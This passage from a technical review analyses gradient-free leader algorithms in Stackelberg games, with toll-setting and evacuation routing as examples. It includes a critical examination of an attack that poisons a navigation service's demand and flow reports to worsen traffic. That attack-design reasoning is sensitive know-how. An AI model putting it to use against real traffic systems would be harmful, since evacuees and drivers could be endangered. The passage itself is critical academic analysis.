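| 3 | −0.109 | 0.194 |
| 5 | −0.121 | 0.235 |
| fully settled | −0.125 | 0.25 |

Guarantees are similar when the follower's responses are slightly inaccurate. In *Solving Strongly Convex and Smooth Stackelberg Games Without Modeling the Follower*, Li and Han (2023) study a leader who estimates its gradient from outcomes and receives only approximately optimal responses. They prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, but only until the leader reaches a neighbourhood of the best point. The proof requires the reduced objective to be strongly convex.

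### A probe that changes at every step

The single-loop design has a more serious problem when the attacker draws a fresh random probe at every step while the drivers close only a fraction β of the gap. The traffic then reflects only a fraction β of the drivers' full response to the current probe, and the effects of older probes average out because their signs are independent of the current one. The mean estimate at a = 0 is therefore −0.125β. With β = 0.01, it is −0.00125, one hundredth of the slope.

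A smaller leader step does not help, because the size of the probe does not depend on η. The single-loop conditions make the problem worse because they require β to go to zero when the followers are noisy, and the part of the gradient that the attacker can detect then goes to zero too. In the limit, the attacker detects only the penalty for distortion and returns to the honest report.

The simplest remedy is to hold each probe for K follower steps, which raises the detectable fraction of the effect from β to 1 − (1 − β)^K. Detecting 99% of the effect takes about 460 steps per probe if β = 0.01, and seven if β = ½.

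The tracking calculation from above gives the joint conditions on the step sizes, the radius and the holding time. Write ρ = 1 − β for the fraction of the gap that remains after one follower step. Between one trial and the next, the reported parameters change by at most 2r because of the new probe and by ηG because of the leader's update, where G is now the largest length of the gradient estimate. If L changes by at most M for each unit of traffic, the lag adds an error to the estimate of at most

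nMA · ρ^K/(1 − ρ^K) · (2 + ηG/r).

The 2 comes from the probes, and only a larger K can reduce its contribution. The term ηG/r comes from the leader's own movement and grows as the radius shrinks. Without a baseline, G is nLmax/r, so this term is of order η/r². For a smooth objective and parameters that stay bounded, the following conditions make all errors vanish, with t now counting the leader's updates:

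- rₜ → 0, which removes the blurring
- Kₜβₜ → ∞, so that the followers complete their response to each probe
- ηₜ/rₜ² stays bounded, so that the leader's own movement does not outrun them
- Σ ηₜ = ∞ and Σ (ηₜ/rₜ)² < ∞, where r appears because the noise in each estimate is of order 1/r

If β is constant, one choice that works is ηₜ = 1/t, rₜ = t^(−1/6) and a holding time K that grows like log t. The leader then moves much more slowly per follower step than the followers do, because η goes to zero while Kβ grows.

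Liu, Li and Wai (2023), in *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data*, prove a finite-time result for a closely related problem. In performative prediction, as in the decision-dependent problems mentioned earlier, the data react to the learner's choices. Here the data drift gradually towards their new distribution, in a way that depends on their current state, and the learner sees only values of the loss. The algorithm uses every observation made during the drift instead of discarding the early ones, and it shrinks two step sizes at different rates to balance progress against bias. It needs about 1/ε³ samples to bring the expected squared gradient below ε, for an objective that need not be convex. Bringing the length of the gradient below ε therefore takes about 1/ε⁶ samples. This is the same power of ε as for the batches of one-point estimates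 earlier, where the followers settled before every observation, so the lag adds only a logarithmic factor to the dependence on ε.

### A leader without a model of the followers

*Follower Agnostic Learning in Stackelberg Games* (Maheshwari, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), presented at a control conference in December 2024, gives the most complete analysis for road traffic. The leader does not know the followers' objectives, their available choices, or how they adapt. The main example is a planner who sets tolls without knowing how many people travel between which places.

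Each round of the algorithm has the following steps:

1. The leader draws a random direction u of length r and tests two settings, θ and θ + u.
2. For each setting, the followers start from the same state and adapt for K steps by their own rule.
3. The leader observes the two outcomes, multiplies their difference by (n/r²)u, and takes a step of size η against the result.
4. In the next round, both tests start from the state that the followers reached under the unperturbed θ.

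The method is nested and uses a two-point estimate, but it runs a small fixed number K of follower updates instead of letting the followers settle completely. Starting both tests from the same state cancels most of the lag, as in the two-road network. A simulation can do this easily by copying the state. A city has only one stream of traffic, so its planner would have to run the tests one after the other, and drivers' lingering response to one test would add noise to the next.

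The analysis assumes that the reduced objective is smooth and that each θ has exactly one equilibrium, which moves at most in proportion to the change in θ. The followers' rule must be stable, so that a small change in θ leads to a proportionally small change in their state after K steps. The rule must also converge to the equilibrium, with either the distance shrinking by a constant factor ρ per step or the squared distance shrinking more slowly, like K^(−λ) for some positive λ.

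For followers who move downhill on a convex function, the extended version of the paper bounds the change in their state after K steps. The bound grows exponentially with K, which would be a problem because the theorem later requires large K, but it is looser than necessary. If the followers' step size is small enough, moving downhill on a convex function never pushes two states further apart, so the bound grows only in proportion to K. For followers who contract by a constant factor, the bound stays below a fixed limit for all K.

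Maheshwari and colleagues split the leader's estimate into the true gradient and three errors:

- The blurring error is the bias from smoothing. The paper bounds its square by L₁²r²n²/4, but the earlier bias bound of L₁r applies here too and gives L₁²r², without the factor n²/4.
- The direction error arises because one random direction says little about the others. Its mean square is at most 4n²L₀², but it averages to zero.
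- The lag error arises because the followers have had only K steps. Its square is at most a constant times n²/r² times the sum of the squared distances of the two follower states from their equilibria.

Apart from these errors, one step lowers the objective on average by at least η/2 times the squared gradient. The blurring and lag errors enter with the factor η, so a smaller step does not reduce them relative to the progress made. The direction error averages to zero and enters with η², so small steps suppress it. The lag error has to shrink in another way, through the follower steps. The proof tracks the squared distances from round to round. In each round, K follower steps multiply the squared distance by α, which falls as K grows, while the leader's movement and the new probe add to it. The proof separates these effects with the inequality (x + y)² ≤ 2x² + 2y², so it requires 2α to be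 below 1 for the distance to shrink from round to round.

With ηₜ proportional to 1/(n√t) and rₜ proportional to 1/(√n · t^(1/4)), the smallest expected squared gradient in T rounds is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

n/√T + n³ · α/(1 − α) · (1 + 1/√T).

The term n/√T comes from the progress of gradient descent with noisy estimates. Setting it equal to ε² gives T = n²/ε⁴ rounds, a factor of 1/ε² fewer than the batches of one-point estimates needed. The other term does not go to zero as T grows. It is the price of not letting the followers settle, and only a larger K reduces it. If the followers' distance shrinks by a factor ρ per step, the paper sets α = ρ^K, and

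K ≥ (½ log T + 2 log n)/|log ρ|

makes the lag term no larger than n/√T. For slower, polynomial convergence K has to be at least T^(1/(2λ)) n^(2/λ), which can be enormous when n is large.

The factor n³ should be n². The proof drops the radius's factor of 1/√n when it sums the squared radii over the rounds. Restoring it makes the part of the lag term that persists for large T equal to n²α/(1 − α). This agrees with a direct estimate, in which the probe leaves a squared lag of order αr², and multiplying by n²/r² gives n²α.

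The smoothness assumption also excludes some traffic problems. It requires the reduced objective to be twice continuously differentiable everywhere, but in the two-road network the objective is not differentiable at a = 0.5, where road 2 empties. Maheshwari and colleagues say future work should relax this assumption. They also assume that the followers simply adapt, but followers who understood the method could try to mislead the leader.

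### Saddle points and slow followers

The gradient can also be small at a saddle point, where the objective falls in some directions and rises in others, or at a local maximum. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore prove in a second theorem that the algorithm does not converge to such points, assuming that the objective curves downwards in at least one direction at each of them. The proof compares the leader's path with exact gradient descent, which almost never ends at a saddle point from a random starting point.

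The two identical roads from earlier show that this cannot hold for every K. There the leader should move away from the honest report when γ > ½. Let the drivers again close half of the gap per step. If the false delay is θ and the drivers have settled, the true slope of L is (1 − 2γ)θ. After K steps per test the leader instead estimates, on average,

(1 − 2γ(1 − 0.5^K))θ.

With K = 1 this is (1 − γ)θ. For γ = 0.8 it is 0.2θ, while the true slope is −0.6θ. The sign is wrong. Each step moves the leader back towards the honest report, and the random probes do not push it away because they shrink over time. With K = 2 the estimate is −0.2θ, and the leader escapes. (The objective has kinks at θ = 1 and θ = −1, but smoothing them would change nothing near zero.)

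The proof has a gap in its comparison with gradient descent. It shows that the algorithm's path and the gradient descent path stay close over any fixed number of rounds. But the steps shrink, so neither path moves much in a fixed number of late rounds, and the two would stay close even if they were heading in opposite directions. A correct version would need K large enough for the lagged estimate to have the same sign as the true slope.

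### The toll simulation on the Sioux Falls network

Maheshwari and colleagues tested the algorithm on the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, a standard test case in traffic research. Travellers make trips between six pairs of places, with demands of 1, 2, 3, 2, 2 and 1 units. The planner sets a toll on each road, which may be negative if the planner returns the money, and minimises total travel time plus 0.01 times the sum of the squared tolls. The planner can see the traffic on each road but not where people are going. After each change of tolls, travellers shift towards routes with a lower total of travel time and toll, by gradient steps of size 0.005 on the Beckmann function with tolls included.

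Maheshwari and colleagues ran the simulation 12 times, with T = 1,000 rounds and K = 3 follower steps per test. They started each run with random tolls between 0 and 0.1 and random traffic. The planner's objective settled at the same value in every run, which they took as a sign that the runs may have reached the global optimum.

The paper's own theorem does not cover this simulation unless the travellers adapt extremely fast. Pan and Zhu's version of the network has 76 roads, so n = 76 if the planner tolls each of them. With T = 1,000 the condition on K becomes

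K ≥ 12.1/|log ρ|.

For K = 3 steps per test, the condition requires a contraction factor ρ of at most about 0.018, so travellers would have to close more than 98% of the remaining gap in every step. If they closed half of it, the condition would require 18 steps per test, and if they closed a tenth, about 115. The paper does not report a contraction factor.

The follower rule is unlikely to achieve such a small factor. A gradient step of size 0.005 multiplies the distance to the optimum by 0.018 or less only if the function's curvature is between about 196 and 204 in every direction. Roads differ in length and capacity, so the curvature is unlikely to be this uniform. It may even be zero in some directions. Pan and Zhu point out that different mixtures of routes can put the same traffic on every road, and the Beckmann function is flat between such mixtures. The traffic on each road may still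 converge, and the planner's objective depends only on that traffic, but the theorem's assumption is about the mixture of routes.

Part of the mismatch comes from the proof rather than the simulation. The recursion uses squared distances, which shrink by ρ^(2K) in K steps, so setting α = ρ^K is too cautious. Setting α = ρ^(2K) raises the limit on ρ from 0.018 to 0.13. Correcting the power of n as well raises it to about 0.24, which would still require travellers to close three quarters of the gap at every step.

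If ρ is ½, the printed lag term is about 63,000 before constants, which is too large to show how small the gradient became. Even the term n/√T is 2.4. The paper also does not check the theorem's step-size condition. The simulation starts at η = 6, which meets that condition only if L₁ is at most 1/12.

The simulation may work for reasons that the theorem does not cover. The followers under the unperturbed tolls keep adapting from round to round. Over 1,000 rounds they take 3,000 steps while the tolls change less and less, so they are likely to end up close to equilibrium. Only the response to each probe has to develop within three steps, and in the two-road network with ρ = ½, three steps would produce seven eighths of that response.

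Agreement between the runs is weaker evidence for the global optimum than it seems. All 12 runs started with tolls in the same narrow range, and the starting traffic matters little once travellers have adapted. Lag would also affect every run in the same way, so the runs could agree and all miss the optimum. In the two-road network with K = 3, for example, every run would settle at a false delay of 0.194 instead of the optimal 0.25, and the objective there is only 0.0008 above its minimum. A run with a much larger K, or an independent calculation of the best tolls, would show whether the runs reached the optimum, but the paper contains neither.

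### Learning from outcomes without dividing by the radius

Maddux, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Application to Electric Ride-Hailing*, object that an authority often cannot test two settings at once and that the curvature assumption behind the saddle-point theorem is hard to verify. Their leader observes one outcome per round, after the followers have adapted for K steps, and does not estimate a gradient.

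The leader fits a Gaussian process to all the outcomes so far. This statistical model predicts the cost of every untested setting and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The leader next tries the setting whose cost could plausibly be lowest, so it explores where the uncertainty is large and returns to settings that have done well.

If the mean squared distance of the followers from equilibrium falls like K^(−c) for some constant c, the leader's regret over T rounds is at most of order

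T · K^(−c/2) + a learning term.

The learning term grows roughly like √T for the simplest models. The other term comes from the lag. It has no factor of n/r because the leader never divides a difference between outcomes by a small radius. The lag still adds up over the rounds, so K has to grow like T^(1/c) to limit the total. This is faster than the T^(1/(2c)) that the gradient method needs, but the gradient method has the weaker goal of finding a point with a small gradient.

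In a simulation, Maddux and colleagues tested how much lag the method tolerates. An authority sets charging prices in two districts, and three ride-hailing companies with electric fleets decide where to send their cars. The authority wants the cars spread evenly. The researchers let the companies adapt to within a set distance of equilibrium and ran 25 rounds, using random prices in the first five.

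| Distance from equilibrium at which adaptation stopped | Lowest cost found | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000063 | 0.0595 |
| 0.1 | 0.000062 | 0.0590 |
| 0.3 | 0.00092 | 0.0572 |
| 0.5 | 0.0013 | 0.0679 |

Stopping at a distance of 0.1 did not raise the lowest cost. Stopping at 0.5 raised it about twentyfold, but prices set in proportion to each district's revenue would have given a cost of 0.22, more than 100 times as high.

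This tolerance depends on having few parameters. The learning term includes a measure of how much there is to learn about the objective, and for a common choice of model the bound on this measure grows like (log T)^(n+1). The bound is about 330 with two prices and 1,000 rounds, but exceeds 10^64 with 76 tolls, which makes the guarantee empty. The gradient method has to wait longer for the followers because it magnifies the effect of their lag, but its guarantee weakens only as a power of n.

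## Objectives with kinks

The leader's objective has a kink wherever a route gains its first driver or loses its last. In the two-road network, this happens at a false delay of a = 0.5, where road 2 empties. The slope of L jumps there from 0.125 to 0.5, and further distortion adds no more delay.

The kinks come from the rule that traffic on a road cannot fall below zero, since the travel times themselves have no kinks. Masiha and colleagues show this in Pigou's network, where a planner sets the constant travel time θ of one road. For θ between 0 and 1, a share θ of the drivers takes the other road. That share stays at 0 for lower θ and at 1 for higher θ, so it has kinks at θ = 0 and θ = 1. The total travel time equals θ up to θ = 1 and stays at 1 after that, so it has a kink only at θ = 1. Masiha and colleagues also construct an example in which the number of kinks grows at least in proportion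 to the number of available routes.

### What fails in the smooth analysis

Pan and Zhu prove that the equilibrium traffic is differentiable under strict complementarity, which fails at a = 0.5. To get a finite L₁, they also assume that the derivative of the response is bounded and changes at a limited rate. They conclude that the poisoned price of anarchy is continuously differentiable in the attack parameters, but this holds only away from kinks. The example has a kink even though its two latencies are smooth, increasing and convex, as Pan and Zhu require. A kink also appears when the attacker misreports flows instead of adding a delay. Road 2 empties once the attacker reports a quarter of road 1's traffic as being on road 2, and the slope of the total latency drops from 2 to 0.

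A kink doesn't affect the sampling-error part of the sample bound's proof, because the vector Bernstein inequality needs only independent draws of bounded length. The blurring-bias part fails, because the rule r = ε/(2L₁) gives no positive radius when L₁ is infinite. The mean estimate at a = 0.5 is 0.3125 + r/8, which approaches the midpoint between the slopes on the two sides as r shrinks, but L has no gradient at a = 0.5 to estimate. Slightly below 0.5 the gradient exists, but a radius that reaches past the kink distorts the estimate, as it did earlier at a = 0.45, and the attacker doesn't know where the kink is. The argument that accurate gradients lead to a stationary point also fails, because it uses a step size of 1/L₁.

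Even a point with a small gradient may not exist. When γ = S_opt = 0.71875, the slope of L is −0.25 just below a = 0.5 and 0.5 just above, so the minimum is at the kink. The slope is never smaller than 0.25 in size. An attacker who stops only when the gradient is small will therefore never stop, and with a fixed step size will jump back and forth across the minimum.

### Clarke and Goldstein stationary points

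The Clarke subdifferential replaces the gradient at a kink with a set. The set at θ contains every limit of gradients taken at differentiable points approaching θ, together with all weighted averages of those limits. Such points always exist because a function with a finite L₀ is differentiable almost everywhere. Where the gradient exists and is continuous, the set contains only the gradient. At a = 0.5 with the original γ of 0.359375, the set is the interval from 0.125 to 0.5. With γ = S_opt it runs from −0.25 to 0.5. A point is Clarke stationary if its set contains zero, so the minimum at the kink now qualifies.

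This test is still too demanding for a leader who sees only outcomes. Fischer and Paccagnan (2026), in *Black-Box Followers, White-Box Leaders*, cite proofs that no method using only function values can reach a Clarke stationary point of a general kinked, non-convex function in finite time, and that even getting near one can take exponentially many queries.

A weaker test goes back to a 1977 paper by Allen Goldstein. The test uses the Clarke sets of all points within a distance δ of θ, together with all weighted averages of their members. If this larger set contains a vector of length at most ε, then θ is a (δ, ε)-Goldstein stationary point. With γ = S_opt, every a within δ of 0.5 passes for any ε, so the test locates the kink only to within δ.

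Randomised smoothing suits this test very well. Kinks take up no volume, so the gradient of the blurred objective is the average of the ordinary gradients in the ball:

∇L_r(θ) = E[∇L(θ + v)], where v is a random point in the ball of radius r.

With the original γ and r = 0.1, the slope averages 0.1 between a = 0.4 and a = 0.5, and 0.55 between a = 0.5 and a = 0.6. The mean of the two, 0.325, matches the formula 0.3125 + r/8. An average of gradients within r of θ belongs to the Goldstein set of radius r. A point where ∇L_r has length at most ε is therefore (r, ε)-Goldstein stationary, and the analysis does not have to account for the blurring bias. With γ = S_opt and r = 0.1, the blurred slope is zero at a ≈ 0.464, where L is about 0.009 above its minimum.

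Blurring also restores a usable step size. With one parameter, the slope of L_r is [L(θ + r) − L(θ − r)]/(2r), which changes by at most L₀/r per unit of θ. With n parameters the limit is of order √n · L₀/r, and this replaces L₁. Now repeat the count from the smooth case. One-point estimates without a baseline still need about n²/(r²ε²) trials per round, and the number of rounds grows like √n/(rε²). Ignoring the limits on the allowed reports, an attacker would need a total of order

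n^(5/2) / (r³ε⁴)

trials to find a Goldstein stationary point. Kinks therefore leave the attacker with a polynomial cost but a weaker kind of solution.

### Masiha and colleagues' method

Masiha and colleagues build a complete algorithm on this idea in their paper of February 2026. Their planner computes equilibria on a model, and an inner solver and an outer update share the work. In the notation used here, the planner has n parameters and the algorithm runs T rounds, with m random directions per round and K solver steps per equilibrium. (They write ρ for the smoothing radius r.)

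The inner solver is the Frank-Wolfe method. From the current traffic, each step does the following:

1. Calculate the travel time on every road.
2. Find the fastest route at those times.
3. Shift a fraction of all traffic to that route, choosing the fraction that makes the Beckmann function smallest.

A shortest-path algorithm finds the fastest route directly, so the solver never has to list the routes. The Beckmann function's excess over its minimum falls like 1/K.

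The outer update draws m directions uᵢ of length r and computes two equilibria for each, one at θ + uᵢ and one at θ − uᵢ. The gradient estimate is

ĝ = (n/(2r²m)) Σ [L̂(θ + uᵢ) − L̂(θ − uᵢ)] uᵢ,

where L̂ is the objective at the solver's approximate equilibrium. The planner then takes a step of size η against ĝ and moves back to the nearest allowed point.

The analysis requires the reduced objective to have a finite L₀. Earlier this relied on a minimum latency slope, but the proof can instead use the weaker condition that the Beckmann function grows at least quadratically around each equilibrium. The straight-line latencies in the experiments have a minimum slope. The degree-four curves common in traffic engineering don't, because their slope is zero on an empty road, which is where a route gains its first driver. Quadratic growth may still hold with these curves, since drivers who move to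 the empty road must leave one that already carries traffic and has a positive slope.

The theorem bounds the smallest member of the Goldstein set at a randomly chosen round. Where limits on θ apply, it measures how far a projected step would move, divided by η. Up to constants, the expected value is at most

√((Δ + 2rL₀)/(ηT)) + (n/r) · M · ε_q + √(n/m) · L₀.

As before, Δ is the gap between the starting value and the minimum, and M limits how fast the leader's objective changes with the traffic. ε_q is the solver's root-mean-square distance from the true equilibrium. The ηT term shrinks as the leader has more time to move. The √(n/m) term comes from the random directions and shrinks as more directions are used. The ε_q term is the solver's error, which dividing by the radius magnifies, just as it magnified the drivers' lag. The bound does not account for cancellation between the two runs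 of a pair, although cancellation removed most of the lag in the two-road network. The bound also has no term for blurring bias.

To make the whole sum smaller than ε, each part has to be of order ε. With η proportional to r/(L₀√n), this gives

- m of order n/ε² directions per round
- T of order √n/(rε²) rounds
- ε_q of order rε/n, and so K of order n²/(r²ε²) solver steps, because the squared distance falls like 1/K.

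The total number of solver steps, 2TmK, grows like r^(−3)ε^(−6), the rate Masiha and colleagues state. Their formulas also imply a factor of n^(7/2). Halving the radius multiplies the number of steps by eight, and halving ε multiplies it by 64. Most of this total comes from computing each equilibrium accurately. The number of equilibria is of order n^(3/2)/(rε⁴), much smaller than for one-point estimates, because the difference between two exact outcomes shrinks along with r.

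### Tests on three road networks

In the experiments, the planner divides a fixed budget of extra capacity among the roads to reduce total travel time. The road data come from Winnipeg, Chicago and Philadelphia, in networks of 82, 118 and 176 roads. The followers choose ordinary routes only in Winnipeg. The other two cases are deliberately harder, because finding the best choice at given travel times is NP-hard. For these, the solver uses a decision diagram, a compressed list of all permitted choices that it builds once and reuses.

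The baseline is a 2021 method by Sakaue and Nakamura, which replaces the solver with a smoothed version and differentiates through all of its steps. Both methods ran 3,000 solver steps per equilibrium.

| Data from | What each follower chooses | Possible choices | Speed-up per round | Peak memory: new method / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winnipeg | a route between two places | 31 million | about 23 times | 0.28 / 10.2 GiB |
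| Chicago | a path through every junction once | 2.5 million | about 61 times | 0.37 / 15.9 GiB |
| Philadelphia | a round trip through fixed places | 381 trillion | up to about 1,000 times | at most 1.7 / 194 GiB |

In Winnipeg and Chicago, the two methods reached similar total travel times and solved the equilibria about equally well. In Philadelphia, the baseline completed at most five rounds in ten hours, while the new method took about 37 seconds per round with the full diagram. The new method is faster partly because it runs many independent equilibrium computations in parallel.

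For cases like Philadelphia, Masiha and colleagues also offer a solver that needs less computation because it examines only a random sample of choices at each step. If the sample includes a best choice with probability κ, the solver's error falls like 1/(κK). When all round trips are equally likely to be drawn and only one is best, a sample of 1,000 contains it about 2.6 times in a trillion, and this version made almost no progress in the experiment. Another version draws the length of the trip first and then a trip of that length, which makes short trips much more likely to be sampled. This helps because travel times are never negative, so the fastest trips tend to be short. With 1,000 samples, this version matched the full diagram's results and ran six to seven times as fast.

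The theorem does not explain how well the method worked. For n = 82 and r = ε = 0.1, it requires tens of millions of solver steps per equilibrium, ignoring constants, but the experiments used 3,000. Masiha and colleagues instead checked the solver's accuracy with a gap that bounds how far the Beckmann function is from its minimum. The speed-ups mean little to an attacker on real roads, who cannot differentiate through the drivers' response and must wait for drivers to settle after each trial.

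### Blurring only the followers' response

Masiha and colleagues blur the whole objective, but a toll authority knows its own goals exactly and lacks only a model of the drivers. Fischer and Paccagnan therefore blur only the drivers' response. Their leader observes the traffic on every road, which Pan and Zhu's attacker cannot do. In each round it draws one direction u of length r and observes three equilibria, at θ, θ + u and θ − u. It then estimates how the traffic responds,

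H = (n/(2r²)) (q*(θ + u) − q*(θ − u)) uᵀ,

and inserts H into the exact formula for the gradient:

g = ∂L/∂θ + Hᵀ ∂L/∂q, evaluated at q = q*(θ).

Their bound on the noise in g is lower than the corresponding bound for blurring the whole objective.

At a = 0.5 in the two-road network, with the original γ and r = 0.1, the blurred response moves a quarter of a unit of traffic per unit of false delay, halfway between ½ and 0. The estimate is 0.5 − ½ · 0.25 · 1.5 = 0.3125, where 1.5 is the difference between the two roads' marginal costs. The estimate is the midpoint of the two slopes and is the same for every r up to 2.

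Fischer and Paccagnan define a matching test. Their partial Goldstein set contains the possible derivatives of the response within distance δ but keeps the leader's own derivatives fixed at θ. At a = 0.5, it is the interval from 0.125 to 0.5 for any δ. The ordinary Goldstein set widens with δ and runs from 0.075 to 0.6 at δ = 0.1.

Neither test is stricter in general, as two of their examples show. In one, the objective is (x − 1)² + |x|, where |x| is the followers' response, and the minimum is at x = ½. At x = 0 the slope is −3 on the left and −1 on the right, so moving right lowers the objective. Yet x = 0 is Goldstein stationary for every δ of ½ or more, because the minimum is within δ. The partial set stays between −3 and −1, so the partial test rejects the point. In the other example, the response has a kink that cancels out of the objective, as at θ = 0 in Pigou's network, but the partial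 set still includes it. The partial test therefore accepts x = 0 once δ reaches 1, although the objective has no stationary point closer than 1.5.

Their convergence theorem covers both tests. It assumes that each θ has a unique equilibrium, that the equilibrium moves at most in proportion to θ, and that the leader's own objective is smooth with bounded derivatives. If r is the smaller of δ and a constant times ε, then after

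T of order n^(3/2)/(rε⁴)

rounds, a randomly chosen round is, in expectation, a (δ, ε)-stationary point. This is the same order as the number of equilibria in the method of Masiha and colleagues. When ε is small, r is proportional to ε and T grows like n^(3/2)/ε⁵.

The radius has to shrink with ε because the estimate is biased. The leader's derivatives use the traffic at θ, while H describes the blurred traffic, and the mismatch is of order r however many rounds the leader runs. For the partial test, the average of H is an average of nearby derivatives, so the average of g belongs to the partial Goldstein set. For the ordinary test, the proof shows that the gradient of the leader's objective at the blurred response lies within a constant times r of the ordinary Goldstein set.

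The theorem does not allow limits on θ, so it doesn't cover Pan and Zhu's matrices. It also doesn't strictly cover the toll objective that Fischer and Paccagnan test, because the derivative of its penalty on squared tolls grows without bound. In tests on 225 random networks with 12 to 119 roads, the method still beat the fully blurred method on every network after 10, 25 and 50 rounds. It led in the median even when the fully blurred method averaged four pairs of equilibria per round.

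### Smoothed solutions and true local solutions

All these guarantees ensure that some average of nearby gradients is small, but not that the leader has found a local optimum. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) argue in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* that these two conditions can differ greatly. In their setting, the leader randomizes over a finite set of actions, and the follower responds from another finite set. The leader's strategies divide into regions, one for each follower action, and the leader's payoff jumps at the borders. They call a strategy a local Stackelberg solution if no strategy within distance δ improves the leader's payoff by more than εδ. The smoothed version applies the same test to the payoff averaged over random noise in the leader's strategy.

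In their counterexample, three regions meet at a point, and the region with the highest payoff is very thin. Noise almost never lands in the thin region, so that region barely affects the averaged payoff, and the meeting point passes the smoothed test. The only true local solution is elsewhere in the thin region and has a substantially higher payoff.

Traffic objectives with a finite L₀ have no such jumps. Blurring changes the value of L by at most L₀r at any point, so the global minimum of the blurred objective is within 2L₀r of the true one. But a leader who follows gradients may never get there, and thin regions can mislead this leader even without jumps. Consider the function

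L(θ) = −max(0, θ₁ − ‖(θ₂, …, θₙ)‖).

A leader's objective L could be flat except in a valley that starts at the origin and widens at 45 degrees on every side. Straight down the valley, L falls by 1 per unit of distance. At the origin, the blurred slope in that direction equals the fraction of all directions that point into the valley. That fraction is a quarter with two parameters, but less than one in a trillion with 76, the number of tolls on the Sioux Falls network if each road has one. Shrinking the blur radius r doesn't change it, so any realistic leader would accept the origin as stationary. It is unclear whether road networks can produce valleys like this.

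Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid blurring by searching for the borders directly. Once their algorithm has found some of the borders around a point, it searches only within their intersection, which has fewer dimensions, so a thin region is easier to hit. The leader must see which action the follower takes, so an attacker who observes only a total could not use the method. The running time is polynomial in the number of actions but exponential in 1/(εδ), and they prove that an exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable against a follower who responds to the leader's average past behaviour.

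In security games, a defender divides protection among targets and an attacker picks one to attack. Under mild conditions on how payoffs change with protection, every exact local solution provably gives the defender the same payoff as the global one. The defender can therefore search locally without losing payoff, as long as the search ends at an exact local solution and not just at a solution to a smoothed version of the problem.

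## The evacuation simulation and how followers can resist

Pan and Zhu tested their attack in one simulation, on the Sioux Falls network that Maheshwari and colleagues later used for tolls. Over one month, 34,200 people a day leave four junctions for shelters at ten others. The network has 76 road segments. The time to cross a segment follows the standard formula of the US Bureau of Public Roads,

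ℓ(q) = t₀ (1 + α (q/C)^β),

where t₀ is the time on the empty road and C is its capacity. Pan and Zhu do not give α and β, but the customary values are 0.15 and 4. With these values a road at capacity is 15% slower than an empty one. At twice its capacity it is 3.4 times as slow, and at three times its capacity 13 times. A few badly overloaded roads can therefore dominate the total.

The attacker launches several attacks a day, sees only the total travel time after each, and updates F and D with the algorithm described earlier. The poisoned price of anarchy rises above 4 after 15 days, then falls and levels off at about 3.6 by day 20. On the last day, traffic crowds onto a few high-capacity roads. Four of them, numbers 49, 51, 60 and 63, carry far more than their capacity, and travel there is much slower than at the system optimum.

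A ratio of 3.6 is a large effect. If β is 4, the total for drivers with honest information is at most about 2.15 times the optimum, so the attack raised the total by at least two thirds.

Bad routes may not account for all of this increase. In Pan and Zhu's ratio, the numerator uses traffic at the poisoned equilibrium under the falsified demand, while the denominator uses the optimum under the true demand. If the attacker moves reported trips from a short journey to a long one, the simulated drivers make the long journey, and the ratio rises even if they all take sensible routes. Real evacuees might well go to whichever shelter the navigation service names, but they cannot change where they start. Pan and Zhu do not report how much of the increase comes from F and how much from D.

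### Nine samples for 5,776 parameters

Pan and Zhu report choosing both the sample size m and the weight γ to scale with √76, which is about 8.7. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the attacker averages about nine draws for each estimate of a gradient with 76² = 5,776 entries, while the sample bound given earlier was in the trillions. Each estimate is a combination of the nine directions tried. In a space of this size, nine random directions capture only about √(9/5,776), or 4%, of the gradient's length, and no baseline or noise reduction can recover the rest.

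Pan and Zhu also report no smoothing radius, so they may have left their standard normal perturbations unscaled. In that case, an attacker would start from the honest report, add a standard normal number to each of the 76 entries in a column, and move the result to the nearest allowed column. A rough calculation suggests that the report would then place all of that road's traffic on two or three roads chosen almost at random, which would include the road's true location only about one time in five. The attacker would therefore be comparing nearly random reports with each other.

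The update rule makes this worse because it does not subtract a baseline from the objective L. L is negative in every trial because γ times the price of anarchy far outweighs the distortion term near the honest report. Subtracting the resulting gradient estimate therefore moves F towards every perturbation tried, and only slightly more towards the harmful ones. With nine draws per round, most of the movement is a random walk away from the honest report.

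The ratio may still have reached 3.6 because large distortions of many kinds are harmful in this network. If so, an attacker who distorts the reports enough will do damage without learning much. Pan and Zhu could have tested this by comparing the delays with those caused by equally distorted random reports, but they report no such comparison.

### What the plateau means

Pan and Zhu take the levelling off as a sign that the attacker found a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, but they check neither the gradient nor the Hessian.

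The shrinking step size is a simpler explanation. Pan and Zhu multiply the learning rate by 0.95 as the attack proceeds. If they do so after every update, the total length of all future steps is at most 20 times the largest step possible at the current learning rate. With three updates a day, the learning rate on day 20 is below 5% of its initial value, so the curve would flatten by then whatever strategy the attacker had reached. This schedule also violates the earlier condition that the step sizes add up to infinity.

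The fall in the price of anarchy from above 4 to 3.6 is also hard to interpret. With γ = 8.7, it lowers the attacker's payoff by about 3.5 units. Moving one road's entire reported traffic to another road adds 1 unit of distortion, so the attacker would gain overall only by also correcting the equivalent of three or four completely misreported roads. That may have happened, but Pan and Zhu plot the price of anarchy, not the attacker's objective. They also warn that when γ is too large, there may be no allowed report that satisfies the zero-gradient condition.

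The run shows that harmful reports exist in this network, since the ratio of 3.6 applies to a specific pair of matrices and holds however the attacker found them. It also shows that an attacker who sees only totals can find such reports within a simulated month, even with far fewer trials than the theory requires. It does not show that the attacker succeeded because of gradient estimation.

### Drivers who settle several times a day

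Each update needs about nine trials for F and nine for D, so even one update a day requires 18 equilibria. In each trial, drivers fully believe the falsified reports and reach equilibrium. Wardrop's equilibrium usually describes habits that form over many trips. Evacuees probably make the trip only once, so the navigation service would have to compute the equilibrium from false data 18 times a day, and every driver would have to follow its directions.

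If drivers adjust more slowly than the attacker, the attacker may become the follower. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, studied a decision-maker who judges people with a predictive model while those people adapt to it. They found that a decision-maker who updates faster than the people adapt can end up as the follower. Similarly, an attacker who changes its reports many times a day, while drivers change their habits over weeks, may end up reacting to existing traffic patterns rather than shaping new ones.

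### Recovery after a single attack

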